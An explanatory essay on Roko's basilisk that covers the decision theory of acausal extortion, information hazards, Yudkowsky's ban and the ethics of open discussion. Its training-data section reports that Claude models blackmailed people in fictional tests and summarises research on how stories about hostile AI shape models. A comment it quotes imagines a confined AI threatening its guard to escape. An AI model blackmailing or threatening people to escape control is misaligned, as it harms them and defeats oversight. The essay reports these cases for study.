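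Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed by a future AI even if they tried. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting after convincing the other that both will cooperate. For the AI, defecting means not torturing anyone, and a person would need very strong knowledge of how the AI thinks to rule that out. A LessWrong moderator's 2023 guide for worried users, *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, likewise argues that modelling an AI well enough to strike a specific, conditional deal with it would take something like a planet-sized brain, and that vaguely imagining a future AI isn't enough.

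In the 2026 post, the user replies that a person doesn't need to model the whole AI. Most of a superintelligent mind would have no bearing on whether it tortures a human, and the part that does may be a short argument that a human can follow. The user also considers whether the AI could go through that argument in a "sandbox", a sealed-off part of its mind, and then ignore the conclusion. On the user's view of decision theory, the same reasoning settles both what the person concludes and what the AI does. The AI would therefore have to act on a sound argument for torture, so if it can ignore the conclusion, the argument was never sound and the person was wrong to accept it.

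In effect, Yudkowsky objects that the person was wrong to accept the short argument, which goes from "people respond to threats" to "an AI has reason to threaten them". An AI that reasons this far can also consider bluffing. Whether it bluffs depends on whether it expects people to notice, and that depends on how well they understand it. A person who understands only the short argument can't tell whether the AI would carry out its threat, so the AI can safely bluff. In LessWrong's example, Alice could rule out a bluff because she had every line of Bob's program.

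Yudkowsky also said he knew of other obstacles but wouldn't describe them in case somebody could exploit a flaw in his reasoning. The 2026 post raises the question of whether he has such arguments or only wants to reassure people. Nobody else can evaluate the unpublished arguments, so the case depends on the ones he has published.

*p* stays above zero despite the bluffing problem, because an AI could make the same mistake as the frightened reader and punish people for not helping, even though it gained nothing by doing so. But that possibility is much narrower than a superintelligence that has good reason to punish people. Other AIs might torture people out of spite or because of a design fault, and there is little reason to think helping to build one would keep anybody safe. Those cases belong with the opposite threats that may cancel out the familiar one.

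### Refusing every threat

In his angry 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky advised people to accept all acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail. (In an acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate each do something the other values because each has worked out that the other will do the same.) This advice does not depend on whether the AI would bluff. He called it an obvious equilibrium, though he admitted that he couldn't yet prove it formally. Someone who always ignores blackmail has a refusal policy, a settled disposition never to do what a threat demands. An AI that knows a person has such a policy would know that threatening them is a waste of effort.

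Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer foresees this, so she sends the letter. A victim who follows FDT would refuse even after receiving the letter, reasoning that agents who refuse almost never receive one. The blackmailer foresees that too and never sends it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar case involving an AI that trades shares. A researcher can release a virus that will cost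 the AI at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

Even under FDT, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer sends the letter to few enough of the people who won't pay. If 0.09% of them get it, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying. Above 0.1%, Yudkowsky and Soares's agent pays. (They give 0.011% as an error rate at which it would pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110.) The limit is the demand divided by the harm. In the share-trading example it would be two-thirds, so refusing would make sense even against a very careless blackmailer.

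With the losses assumed in the insurance argument, the limit is still 1 in 10 million. A refusal policy doesn't change that limit and can only lower *p*, by removing the AI's reason to punish the person.

How much one person's refusal weakens the AI's reason to punish depends on what the AI can find out. An AI that could tell how each individual would have reacted to the threat would have no reason to punish people who would have refused anyway. Those who would have given in have already done so, so it would punish people only by mistake. An AI with cruder information would have to adopt one policy for everybody. If 50 people in 1,000 complied, a refusal by one of them would have lowered the response rate only from 5% to 4.9%. A person who refuses might then be punished because other people gave in.

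The blackmailers in both examples would also lose a great deal by carrying out their threats, so they avoid people who would refuse, but an AI might lose very little by torturing someone. It could also commit itself to punishing people however they respond, just as people can commit themselves to refusing whatever it does. FDT doesn't obviously show which side would have to back down. But an AI that punishes people who were never going to comply still loses something and gains nothing, so it would need some reason to think people would give way first.

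Schwarz doubts that refusing is rational once the threat has arrived. If paying a blackmailer $1 would save someone from ruin, he says, of course they should pay. It may be true that a person known never to pay would probably have escaped the blackmail, but this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. *Not Even Wrong* distinguishes between useful dispositions and rational acts. Being known to refuse is useful, but giving in may still be rational once the blackmail has happened.

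Few people could refuse while someone was hurting them. But Schwarz explains how people can refuse threats without following FDT. A proud man may hate giving in to a blackmailer so much that he would rather see them both ruined. Anyone who knows this has little reason to blackmail him. Because his pride changes what he wants, refusing is the better choice even by causal decision theory. Many people feel this way about extortion.

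Roko's AI also asks for much more than a dollar, and nobody has received a letter from it. A person who obeyed would have to give away money or change careers for years, based only on their own guess that there is a threat, when they could refuse by going on as before.

The 2026 post addresses people who fear that they learned about refusal policies too late, after already thinking hard about the threat and taking it seriously. The user considers it very unlikely that such a person could escape the threat by "postcommitting" not to think about it. FDT gives a more hopeful answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent refuses when the time comes, without having vowed to do so in advance, and a good predictor takes that refusal into account. Somebody who has worried about the AI can still decide not to help it, because what matters is how they finally act.

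The AI also gains nothing from worry alone. In the example of 1,000 people, the 950 who didn't comply include both those who only worried and those who laughed at the idea. Someone who has given money out of fear can stop, and each payment they withhold makes the threat less profitable.

### Norms among superintelligences

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a different reason for thinking that a superintelligence wouldn't behave like Roko's AI in his post *Acausal Normalcy*, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length. Stories about acausal trade tend to feature two parties running detailed simulations of each other. Critch thinks it would take far less computation to use short arguments or formal proofs about what the other party would agree to. He also thinks an advanced civilisation would do better to work out what many others value than to deal with one partner at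 a time, because many of them might then reward it at the same time.

These civilisations would form something like a society, with norms as well as trades, and could refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. Critch expects the most widely shared norms to be fairly ordinary ones about respecting boundaries, such as not entering someone's home, or their planet, without consent. Torturing people for failing to help would break such a norm. An AI that did it might gain a few frightened human helpers but lose the goodwill of a much larger number of powerful agents.

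*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* supposes that an AI which tortures people can expect to lose a millionth of the space it could otherwise control, because some friendlier superintelligence objects. To be worthwhile, the torture would have to make the AI's existence more likely by at least a millionth. The user doesn't know whether it could, but finds it very plausible. The bluffing problem makes that doubtful, because the loss has to be outweighed by only the extra help that real torture brings in over a bluff.

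Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey his norms, and says that the norms aren't enough to save anyone from moral atrocities. The moderator who quotes him calls the topic unsettled, and suspects that humans can't take part in such a society yet.

That last point might leave people without protection. The 2026 post suggests that the norms may cover only minds able to reason fluently about one another, which would exclude humans. People treat animals similarly. They recognise that animals can suffer, but leave them out of the bargaining because animals can't argue their case, and kill and eat them in large numbers.

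The post's argument therefore works only if humans understand the AI well enough for its threat to influence them, but not well enough to share in its norms. Both conditions could hold, since people train dogs by scolding them without regarding dogs as parties to an agreement. But a dog learns from scoldings it has already had, and Roko's AI has not yet punished anyone. People could only reason their way to the threat, which requires the fluency the post says they lack.

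Critch's view is also slightly at odds with Yudkowsky's objection, because if short arguments are enough for agents to agree on norms, they might be enough for extortion too. One answer is that a norm depends on what a great many agents would accept, so being wrong about any one of them does little harm. But a threat depends on what one particular AI will do, and a short argument can't show whether that AI is bluffing.

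The objection from human ignorance may also hold only until people build advanced AI. In a comment on the moderator's guide, one reader agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what happens after that point. Advanced AIs might be able to model one another in the detail that Yudkowsky thinks is needed, and an AI acting on people's behalf could then become a target. In 2010, Yudkowsky suggested leaving the matter to a Friendly AI, which could act to cancel out whatever real blackmailers stood to gain. A person who gives in to Roko's threat today does nothing to bring about such a Friendly AI, unless the AI they help to build turns out to be one.

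## The case for keeping the argument quiet

An argument can frighten people even if it is wrong. If Roko's AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone, nobody has a reason to obey it, but a person who hears about it may lose sleep for weeks before realizing this. Some people therefore prefer not to pass the idea on. They often call it an "information hazard", though they tend to use the term too broadly.

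### What counts as an information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where that information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt people, but didn't try to work out how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. An idea can therefore fit his definition even if people shouldn't suppress it. He thinks the best response in many cases is to ignore the hazard.

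The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a clear case of an information hazard. Someone with the right equipment could use it to make the pathogen and harm people whether or not they had read or believed anything. The danger depends on the sequence being accurate, because a serious mistake would probably leave the attacker with nothing that works.

Spoilers are a mild information hazard. Bostrom's father sometimes missed an important football match because of work and avoided the news until he could watch the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched it live, could never resist dropping hints. The hints harmed only the father, who lost an evening's suspense. The research group Convergence Analysis suggests calling such cases "knowledge hazards", because knowing the information directly harms the person who knows it. The group complains that people often use "information hazard" as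 if it meant only these cases, when the most worrying ones endanger everybody else.

The basilisk is more like the spoiler, since any harm falls on the hearer. It would be as serious as the pathogen only if Roko was right about the AI. A spoiler can also do harm even if it's false. If the grandfather had hinted at the wrong winner, his son would still have watched most of the match thinking he knew the result.

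### The types that could apply

If Roko's argument were sound, it would resemble Bostrom's example of blackmail, which can't happen unless the target knows about it. Bostrom calls this a *commitment hazard*, meaning that learning something weakens a person's ability to stick to a course of action. But the case for silence would be weak if it depended on the argument being sound, so this section considers which of Bostrom's other types of information hazard apply.

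An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed instructions. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs, since a physicist can calculate the missing details. Roko's post was also a general idea, but readers would have had to work out how a particular superintelligence would reason, which nobody could do in 2010. The AI wouldn't need the post either, since it could think of making threats by itself.

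An *attention hazard* arises when people draw attention to an idea that is already public. Bostrom's example is a country that talks so much about defending itself against viral attacks that its enemies come to see viral weapons as promising. Roko's post fits this definition fairly well, because LessWrong users had been writing about acausal blackmail for months and the post made one version of it far more prominent. That could frighten more people, but an AI would be no more likely to carry out a threat that doesn't work just because more people had heard it.

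Bostrom illustrates an *ideological hazard* with Bob, who believes everything in a certain scripture and follows all its instructions. Bob doesn't know that one of them is to drink sea water. If someone truthfully tells him about it, he will harm himself because of what he already believes. A reader of Roko's post could be in Bob's position if they already thought that a simulated copy of them would be them, that agents who can't communicate can still threaten each other, and that even a tiny chance of a vast harm should decide what a person does. Someone without those beliefs would have much less reason to do what the AI wants.

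A *Slate* article quoted on LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* concluded that the idea poses no threat to people who don't subscribe to the theories behind it. That is a reasonable claim about who might obey the AI, but people can also fear things they think are very unlikely. Information that makes a person worse off by causing sadness, disappointment or some other psychological effect is called a *psychological reaction hazard*. The basilisk fits this type of information hazard most easily, because the argument only has to upset people, even if they don't accept it or act on it.

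Bostrom's example of bad news is a dying woman whose son has been killed in a distant war. A letter telling her so would fill her last days with despair. But Bostrom notes that, on some views of what makes a life go well, she might still be better off knowing, because her son matters so much to her and she would otherwise die with a false picture of her life. This defense doesn't apply to telling someone about the basilisk if the AI's threat is empty, because the person would suffer without learning any important truth about their life.

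### Whether a false idea can qualify

Bostrom excludes false information from his account of information hazards because he thinks many of the ways it does harm are obvious. Wrongly telling people that a carcinogenic drug is safe is dangerous, but it isn't an information hazard in his sense. So if no future AI will have reason to punish people for not helping, the claim that one will isn't an information hazard either.

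Some true information about the argument might still do the harm. Roko did make the argument, somebody at the Singularity Institute had nightmares about it, and a well-known AI theorist deleted it in alarm. Each of these facts could frighten a person who reasons that clever people wouldn't be so upset about nothing. The example of Bob shows that true information about what a false text says can count as an information hazard. But then almost any falsehood can qualify, since it is always true that somebody said it, and requiring the information to be true would exclude very little.

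It is also possible that some improved version of the argument works, but nobody has produced one. The most anyone can claim is therefore what Convergence Analysis calls a "potential information hazard", where people keep in mind that there might be a risk without having a specific reason to expect one. It warns against applying the stronger label, "information hazard", too freely, for example to all biological research.

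One could instead drop the requirement that the information be true. LessWrong's page comes close to this when it describes a basilisk as any information that harms or endangers the people who hear it. A frightened person suffers just as much if the threat is false, and anyone who cares about them has the same reason to be careful. Bostrom's own catalogue even includes flashing images, which are neither true nor false. In 1997 an explosion with a strobe effect in a Japanese cartoon gave many viewers mild symptoms and sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance, though some of those affected may have been reacting to other people's panic.

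There are two good reasons to keep the narrower meaning of "information hazard". First, people can correct a false claim. They can explain to a frightened reader why the AI probably wouldn't carry out its threat, whereas no explanation makes a pathogen's sequence safe to publish. Bostrom says that when the danger comes from partial information, as with some ideological hazards, the best response may be to provide more information. Second, the label can mislead. Someone who knows Bostrom's definition may conclude that people who call the basilisk an information hazard think the threat is real, which adds to the fear the label is supposed to prevent.

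There can be good reason to keep the argument quiet even if it doesn't count as an information hazard. A parent who doesn't believe in ghosts can still decide not to tell a nervous child a ghost story at bedtime.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for deleting the post

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the ban in 2010. He wanted to spare people nightmares, and he didn't want to give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He later gave a longer explanation on Reddit, in passages that LessWrong's page reproduces.

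He said there that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right. He thought it obvious that an AI pursuing humanity's extrapolated wishes would not torture people for having heard of it. But he had automatically generalised from Roko's scenario to all the similar ones he could see, and that whole class struck him as potentially dangerous. He thought these ideas could not benefit anyone, and could harm the people who thought about them if somebody repaired one so that the usual objections no longer applied. Because he saw "no upside" to hearing about the basilisk, he considered it irrelevant how likely it was to be true.

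Yudkowsky compared posting Roko's idea to what the villains do in the story "BLIT". They spray a deadly image on walls, hoping to destroy some innocent person's mind, and decent people try to clean it off. Yudkowsky judged that Roko had done wrong by Roko's own standards, because Roko thought the idea might work andUp still put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky also called his own shouting foolish, and said he should have made clear that he was not endorsing Roko's conclusion.

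This argument has the same form as the insurance argument. Suppose there is a chance *r* that somebody can repair one of these ideas, a repaired version would do harm *H*, and discussing the ideas brings a benefit *B*. Silence is better whenever *r* × *H* is greater than *B*. If *B* is zero, any chance of a repair justifies silence, so Yudkowsky didn't need to estimate *r*, but he does need to if *B* is even slightly above zero.

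Roko's post may have been useful because it criticised the plan for a Friendly AI. If the plan was flawed, the people working on it would want to know. Yudkowsky regarded the criticism as a red herring, and he may well have been right. But he had written the plan himself, and Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. That is a reason to want someone else to judge whether the criticism had merit, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky acted in bad faith.

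The worry that someone would repair the argument had some basis, since the LessWrong user who defended the threat in April 2026 was attempting to do so in public. Yudkowsky held that experts should never discuss such ideas, even to explain why one fails, in case a reader finds a way around the explanation. He admitted to breaking this rule, with some reluctance, when he explained the bluffing problem in 2014. A community that followed the rule could not check whether a supposed hazard was real, and a frightened member would have to take somebody's word that it wasn't.

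Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), criticises how Yudkowsky handled the matter, whatever the merits of his reasons. If it seemed plausible that someone could repair the argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have loudly scolded Roko for it in a public thread. If it didn't seem plausible, or stopped seeming so after more thought, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. This is a fair criticism of the public scolding and the years-long ban, but it doesn't rule out quietly removing a post, thinking about it for a week and then deciding whether to restore it.

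Yudkowsky's wish to spare people nightmares is easier to defend than his fear of a repaired version of the argument, because the wish makes sense even if no version works. The same reason applies to anyone thinking of telling a friend about the basilisk, not only to someone who runs a forum.

### Consent, suffering and small gains

The ethical case for not telling people rests on three premises:

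1. People can't agree to hear the idea before they know what it is.
2. A few of those who hear it may suffer a great deal.
3. Everyone else gains little from hearing it.

Explaining the basilisk's risk in full means explaining the idea, so people can't learn the full risk before deciding whether to hear it, as a patient can before an operation. Afterwards, they can't choose not to know it, even if they regret learning it, as Roko himself later did.

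Asking for consent before explaining the basilisk is difficult because the argument is so short that any informative warning gives most of it away. It takes only one sentence to say that a future AI might punish people who knew about it and didn't help. The usual objection is that consent doesn't require full knowledge, since people choose to watch horror films without knowing the plot. That works reasonably well for a long film, which can be described without revealing much. A speaker could say only that a speculative argument about AI has upset some people and ask whether the listener wants to hear it, but a warning that vague may make people curious. One reader commented on LessWrong's page that they had just learned "basilisk" could mean a harmful idea and were finding it hard not to search for other examples. Consent isn't an issue for people who have already heard the argument and want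 to know what is wrong with it.

The premise about suffering has some support, since Roko and Yudkowsky both reported that the idea had distressed people at the time. The main objection is that many ordinary subjects also upset a minority of people. A commenter on Bensinger's post named the physics of entropy, which implies that the universe will eventually run down, as one of the ideas that badly damage some people's happiness. Nobody proposes keeping thermodynamics quiet for that reason. But engineers need thermodynamics, and a person who never hears of the basilisk doesn't seem to miss much, so the comparison only counts against silence if the basilisk is useful too.

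People have suggested several uses for the basilisk. Another commenter on the same post argued that a confined AI might try to get out by threatening to simulate and torture its guard. A guard who had met this kind of argument before, the commenter said, would be less likely to panic. The basilisk also raises a real problem in decision theory, which is how agents can be trustworthy enough to make deals without becoming easy to blackmail. Some people enjoy the idea, and one reader thanked Roko because the affair had led them to LessWrong.

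Most of these benefits don't depend on frightening anybody. The example of Alice and Bob teaches the same lesson about decision theory with two imaginary agents and a sum of money, and a guard can learn about manipulative AI without being told that they are in danger. Bostrom's types of information hazard also include the *evocation hazard*, in which a vivid account sets off a reaction that a dry one would not. Anyone who accepts the premise about small gains could therefore teach the decision theory without threatening the reader with torture.

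Suppose that 1,000 people read about the basilisk, and 999 of them are mildly interested for ten minutes each, or about 167 hours in total. The other person worries about it for two hours a day over three months, or about 180 hours. The totals are close, but an hour of dread surely does more harm than an hour of mild interest does good, so it would have been better if none of them had read it. If the idea affects only one person in 100,000 this badly, the others' interest comes to about 16,700 hours, which probably outweighs the dread. It also matters whether that person would otherwise have spent those three months worrying about something else.

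A 2019 comment on LessWrong's page, headed "The Fallacy of Information Hazards", disputes two assumptions that the commenter attributes to people who argue for withholding the idea. They assume that nobody else will think of it, and that nobody can prevent the outcome or reduce the harm, for instance by programming the AI not to behave this way. The case for silence can be made without either assumption. Keeping quiet could spare some people distress even if others thought of the idea independently, and anyone who thinks AI developers need to know about the threat can write to them without telling the public. But silence does have to reduce the number of people who hear about the basilisk, and whether it does is an empirical question.

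This ethical case also supports a much weaker step than a ban, which is not bringing up the basilisk with someone who hasn't asked and seems likely to take it badly. Bostrom similarly notes that mitigation in general can mean putting less effort into spreading certain information, without censoring it.

### Stories about hostile AI as training material

A newer reason for keeping the argument quiet is that discussing it could affect how AI models behave. Language models learn by predicting text, including fiction and forum posts about dangerous AI. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner warned that such text could teach models to behave in the ways their makers fear. A model trained on many accounts of the basilisk punishing people who didn't help might learn to treat that as normal behaviour for a powerful AI. This would require no acausal reasoning,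 and it could happen even if Roko's argument was worthless.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested the general idea by training small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI behaving badly or well. The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. They had based the synthetic documents on some of these questions but not on others, which came from a textbook.

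| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, questions behind the documents | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Extra text about bad AI therefore had a small effect, and none on the textbook questions. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on that text made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of about 230,000 of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini, followed by training in reasoning. The documents affected answers to questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but less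 than in the original study. Whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly made no consistent difference in more realistic conversations and tasks.

The evidence that good stories help is stronger. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests, and concluded that the models had most likely picked up their expectations of AI from science fiction. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories showing good "mental health" to other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), a model trained on 6,000 stories about helpful or dismissive people took on the traits of the characters who most resembled it.

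None of these experiments set out to test stories in which an AI punishes people for not helping to create it. The nearest evidence comes from the extra text about AI behaving badly, such as by deceiving people or seeking power, and it gives little reason to think that one more essay on the basilisk would change how a model behaves. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes the same point about the group's own scenarios of AI catastrophe, calling anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean". The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it sensibly suggests that AI companies can leave such text out of the training data if it turns out to matter. For their filtered model, Tice and colleagues removed many documents, including every one that mentioned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by its initials. That rule alone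 would remove much of what people have written about Roko's basilisk.

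## The case for discussing the argument openly

Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk because he wanted fewer people to think about it, but the ban helped make it famous. It also influenced what outsiders thought the argument was and how many people they thought believed it. Those who favour open discussion often start with this history because it shows what happened when one community banned the topic for five years.

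### What the ban did to the story

RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* notes that when Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, he also removed the comments, which included extensive refutations of the argument. Moderators later removed other threads, which were also generally full of counterarguments. Members who still wanted to discuss the subject wrote contorted posts that avoided naming it.

After the deletion, outsiders had to rely on the material that remained. A few months later, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that the site was suppressing an idea too horrible to know about, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong, the editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years, although its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning.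 They thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, but he was criticising them.

Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* describes how this mistake spread. RationalWiki called the basilisk "an argument used" to win support and even donations, but gave no example of anyone using it that way. Other websites then repeated the claim. Bensinger thinks they confused a conditional statement with a recommendation. Someone who says "if we build this AI, it will torture people who don't donate" may want people to donate, or not to build the AI. He points out that accusing someone of using bad philosophy to extort money is much more serious than saying a visitor once posted bad philosophy on their blog.

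In a July 2014 *Slate* article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", David Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out by Roko's Basilisk". He said that at least some of them accepted all the assumptions behind it, but he didn't say how many. He also quoted a friend's suggestion that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism", without first showing that many people believed in it. One LessWrong user, Gwern, said that only a few members seemed to take the idea very seriously.

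LessWrong's page says the outlets that repeated Auerbach's claim had no evidence for it beyond the moderation itself, but acknowledges that the ban made good information hard to collect. A commenter in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a 2014 LessWrong thread, argued that Yudkowsky couldn't fairly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had censored discussion of it on his own site.

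Some exaggerated claims have outlasted the ban. Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares, and Yudkowsky's deletion notice referred to "at least some readers". A July 2026 blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, repeats *Slate*'s claim that Roko gave several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Writers now also use the ban to attract readers. An IFLScience headline calls the basilisk a banned thought experiment that "you might regret reading about".

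The deletions also provoked a threat from a LessWrong user. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user recalls promising, seven weeks earlier, to raise existential risk by 0.0001% whenever someone censored a post or comment on the site. If that means a one-in-a-million increase in the chance that everyone dies, it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of seven billion people. According to the RationalWiki article, the plan was to email right-wing bloggers in the hope of making some harmful regulation more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in. He censored a post, and the user claimed to have carried out the threat 20 minutes later. The user denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a law, which also discourages behaviour by penalising it.

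### What Yudkowsky admitted

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and that he would have written nothing if he had known how far the affair would spread. The RationalWiki article also quotes him as calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake". But he was admitting that he had handled the matter badly, not that people should discuss such ideas freely. When the webcomic brought curious visitors to LessWrong that November, he told users to "go talk about it somewhere else", though he left their thread up.

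JoshuaFox, a user in that thread, thought the attempt to suppress discussion had been a mistake and that Roko's post should have been "a teaching moment". Yudkowsky could have left the post up and explained underneath it why an AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Readers would have learned some decision theory, and anyone the post frightened would have found the explanation directly below it.

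Other users wanted an explanation without jargon or sarcasm that they could link to. One of them had searched for LessWrong and the basilisk and found RationalWiki at the top, with nothing from Yudkowsky on the first page of results. LessWrong didn't publish its own page about the basilisk until the following year.

### Whether people need to argue in public to find mistakes

Supporters of openness argue that people find mistakes by showing their reasoning to others. Two commenters on Bensinger's post debated this by comparing the basilisk to software. One said that a careful programmer guards against security holes even when none are visible, and saw Yudkowsky's caution as similar. The other agreed about the caution but thought it called for more testing by more people, because code that nobody else examines is likely to keep its faults. The first commenter replied that discussing a hazardous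 idea in public is like running untested code on a critical system, which people shouldn't do if nobody needs the code.

That answer makes sense for an idea that someone has told nobody about, but less sense for Roko's post, which people had already read. Deleting the discussion could not make them forget the threat, but it removed the place where others were checking the argument for errors.

Bensinger thought the ban was a mistake, but he offered a different defence of keeping quiet. If the basilisk is a real danger, he argued, people should first discuss it in private. If it isn't, the argument is transparently bad and there is no important reason to discuss it, except perhaps for fun. A commenter objected that no private channel reaches everyone who might one day build a dangerous AI. If Roko had found a real flaw in a plan for AI, the people who most needed to know might be strangers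 to Yudkowsky.

Bensinger's defence also leaves out people already frightened by a bad argument. Readers who have been lying awake over the threat have a use for another discussion of why it fails, even if a philosopher may not.

Yudkowsky objected that readers could learn from even a good rebuttal what they would have to fix in the argument. A commenter on Bensinger's post shared this worry and thought a public debate would invite people unusually good at decision theory to compete at harming themselves. The April 2026 post was one attempt to get around the rebuttals, though it didn't solve the bluffing problem.

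A rebuttal is more helpful to someone trying to repair the argument if it is hard to think of. Roko's first readers saw within hours that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat, so keeping that objection secret would hardly slow anyone down. A subtle objection that only one expert has noticed might be worth keeping private for a while. The objections Yudkowsky has kept to himself might be of that kind.

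Another commenter saw no danger in a repaired version of the argument. If someone showed that a theory of rational choice required people to obey the basilisk, the commenter would give up the theory. That is a reasonable response to an absurd conclusion, but it may be little help to someone who already believes the theory and is scared.

### Secrecy and people who find the idea alone

Secrecy can make a weak argument look strong. People who learn only that an expert on AI banned the basilisk argument have to guess why, and may well conclude that the expert couldn't answer it. The RationalWiki editor concluded much the same about LessWrong's members. If people can read the argument next to five objections, they can judge it on its merits.

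Those who favour silence can reply that the trouble came from how loudly Yudkowsky suppressed Roko's post, not from the suppression itself. People hear about censorship only when it fails, as another commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out, so the famous failures may be rare exceptions. The commenter described a Reddit forum where a program removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. If Yudkowsky had quietly removed the post and written to Roko privately, the matter might well have ended there.

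But the same commenter noted that people do notice when a whole post disappears after many have seen it. Quiet removal also depends on readers not knowing what the moderators are doing. On a site devoted to good reasoning, members who found out might wonder what other arguments the moderators had hidden from them.

The ban also left people who came across the idea elsewhere with nobody to ask about it. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers kept emailing them for help with an idea that LessWrong refused to discuss. Once open discussion was allowed, a short reply could be enough to help. Somebody answered "No" to a visitor who wrote under Bensinger's post, "So do I have to worry or not? I'm very confused".

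Opponents of open discussion reply that fewer people would need such help if everyone stopped spreading the idea. Rebuttals also don't calm everyone. The RationalWiki article describes people who remained in severe distress even though they knew the idea was silly.

Suppose 1% of people who hear the argument without a rebuttal become badly worried, and a good rebuttal halves this to 0.5%. If open discussion leads 10,000 people to hear both, 50 will be badly worried. Silence does better only if fewer than 5,000 people hear the argument without a rebuttal. In general, silence has to reduce the audience by a larger proportion than rebuttals reduce the risk to each person. LessWrong's ban would fail this test if it increased the audience. LessWrong's page suggests it did, but also warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

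People can discuss the idea openly without pushing it on those who haven't asked about it, for example by publishing a page that worried readers can look up. A user in the webcomic thread said that in the real world "humans eat 'basilisks' for breakfast", but added that it isn't nice to make people read horror stories when they don't want to.

### Explaining a threat and using it

The case for openness applies to people who want to understand the threat or help others understand it, but not to people who use the threat to recruit followers, raise money or scare someone. Although both groups may describe the same AI and the same punishment, they differ in what they are trying to do and what they leave out.

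The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses three common accounts of manipulation, which treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Its examples include pointing out something a person fears about an option and heightening that fear until they change their mind. This can't always be wrong, since a doctor may do it to a patient who smokes, but in that case the danger is real and quitting reduces it.

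A lecturer might teach the basilisk argument by setting out its premises, showing how a prediction could seem to give a later agent influence over an earlier one, and then explaining why the AI would do better to bluff. Some students may feel uneasy, but she gives them the means to judge whether their unease is justified, and she wants nothing from them that depends on their staying afraid. This would not be manipulation under any of the three accounts. The lecture would be harder to defend if she ended it before the objections so that the students went home frightened.

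Someone might post the argument as a joke and tell readers that they are now targets. The RationalWiki article quotes a joke like this, which compares the basilisk to The Game, where people lose whenever they remember that it exists. The writer said he had passed the idea on so that all his friends lost too. Most readers will laugh or shrug, and the joker isn't asking them to do anything, so they are under no pressure.

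The trickery account is more useful here. *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it as the view that a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they shouldn't. On this account, a joker who expects readers to see that the threat is absurd isn't manipulating them, unlike one who knows there is nothing to fear but hopes that a few will really panic. Even without that hope, it would be careless to send the joke to a friend who is prone to this kind of worry. Yudkowsky made a safer joke in the 2014 thread, saying that future superintelligences would condemn people who talk about the basilisk to "an eternity of forum posts" about it.

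A fundraiser who tells donors that a future AI will punish them unless they give is much harder to excuse. The idea that manipulation bypasses reason doesn't explain what is wrong here, because the fundraiser needs donors to follow an argument. The trickery account can explain it if the fundraiser knows the argument is bad, but not if the fundraiser sincerely believes it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects that account as a general theory but grants that it fits many standard cases.

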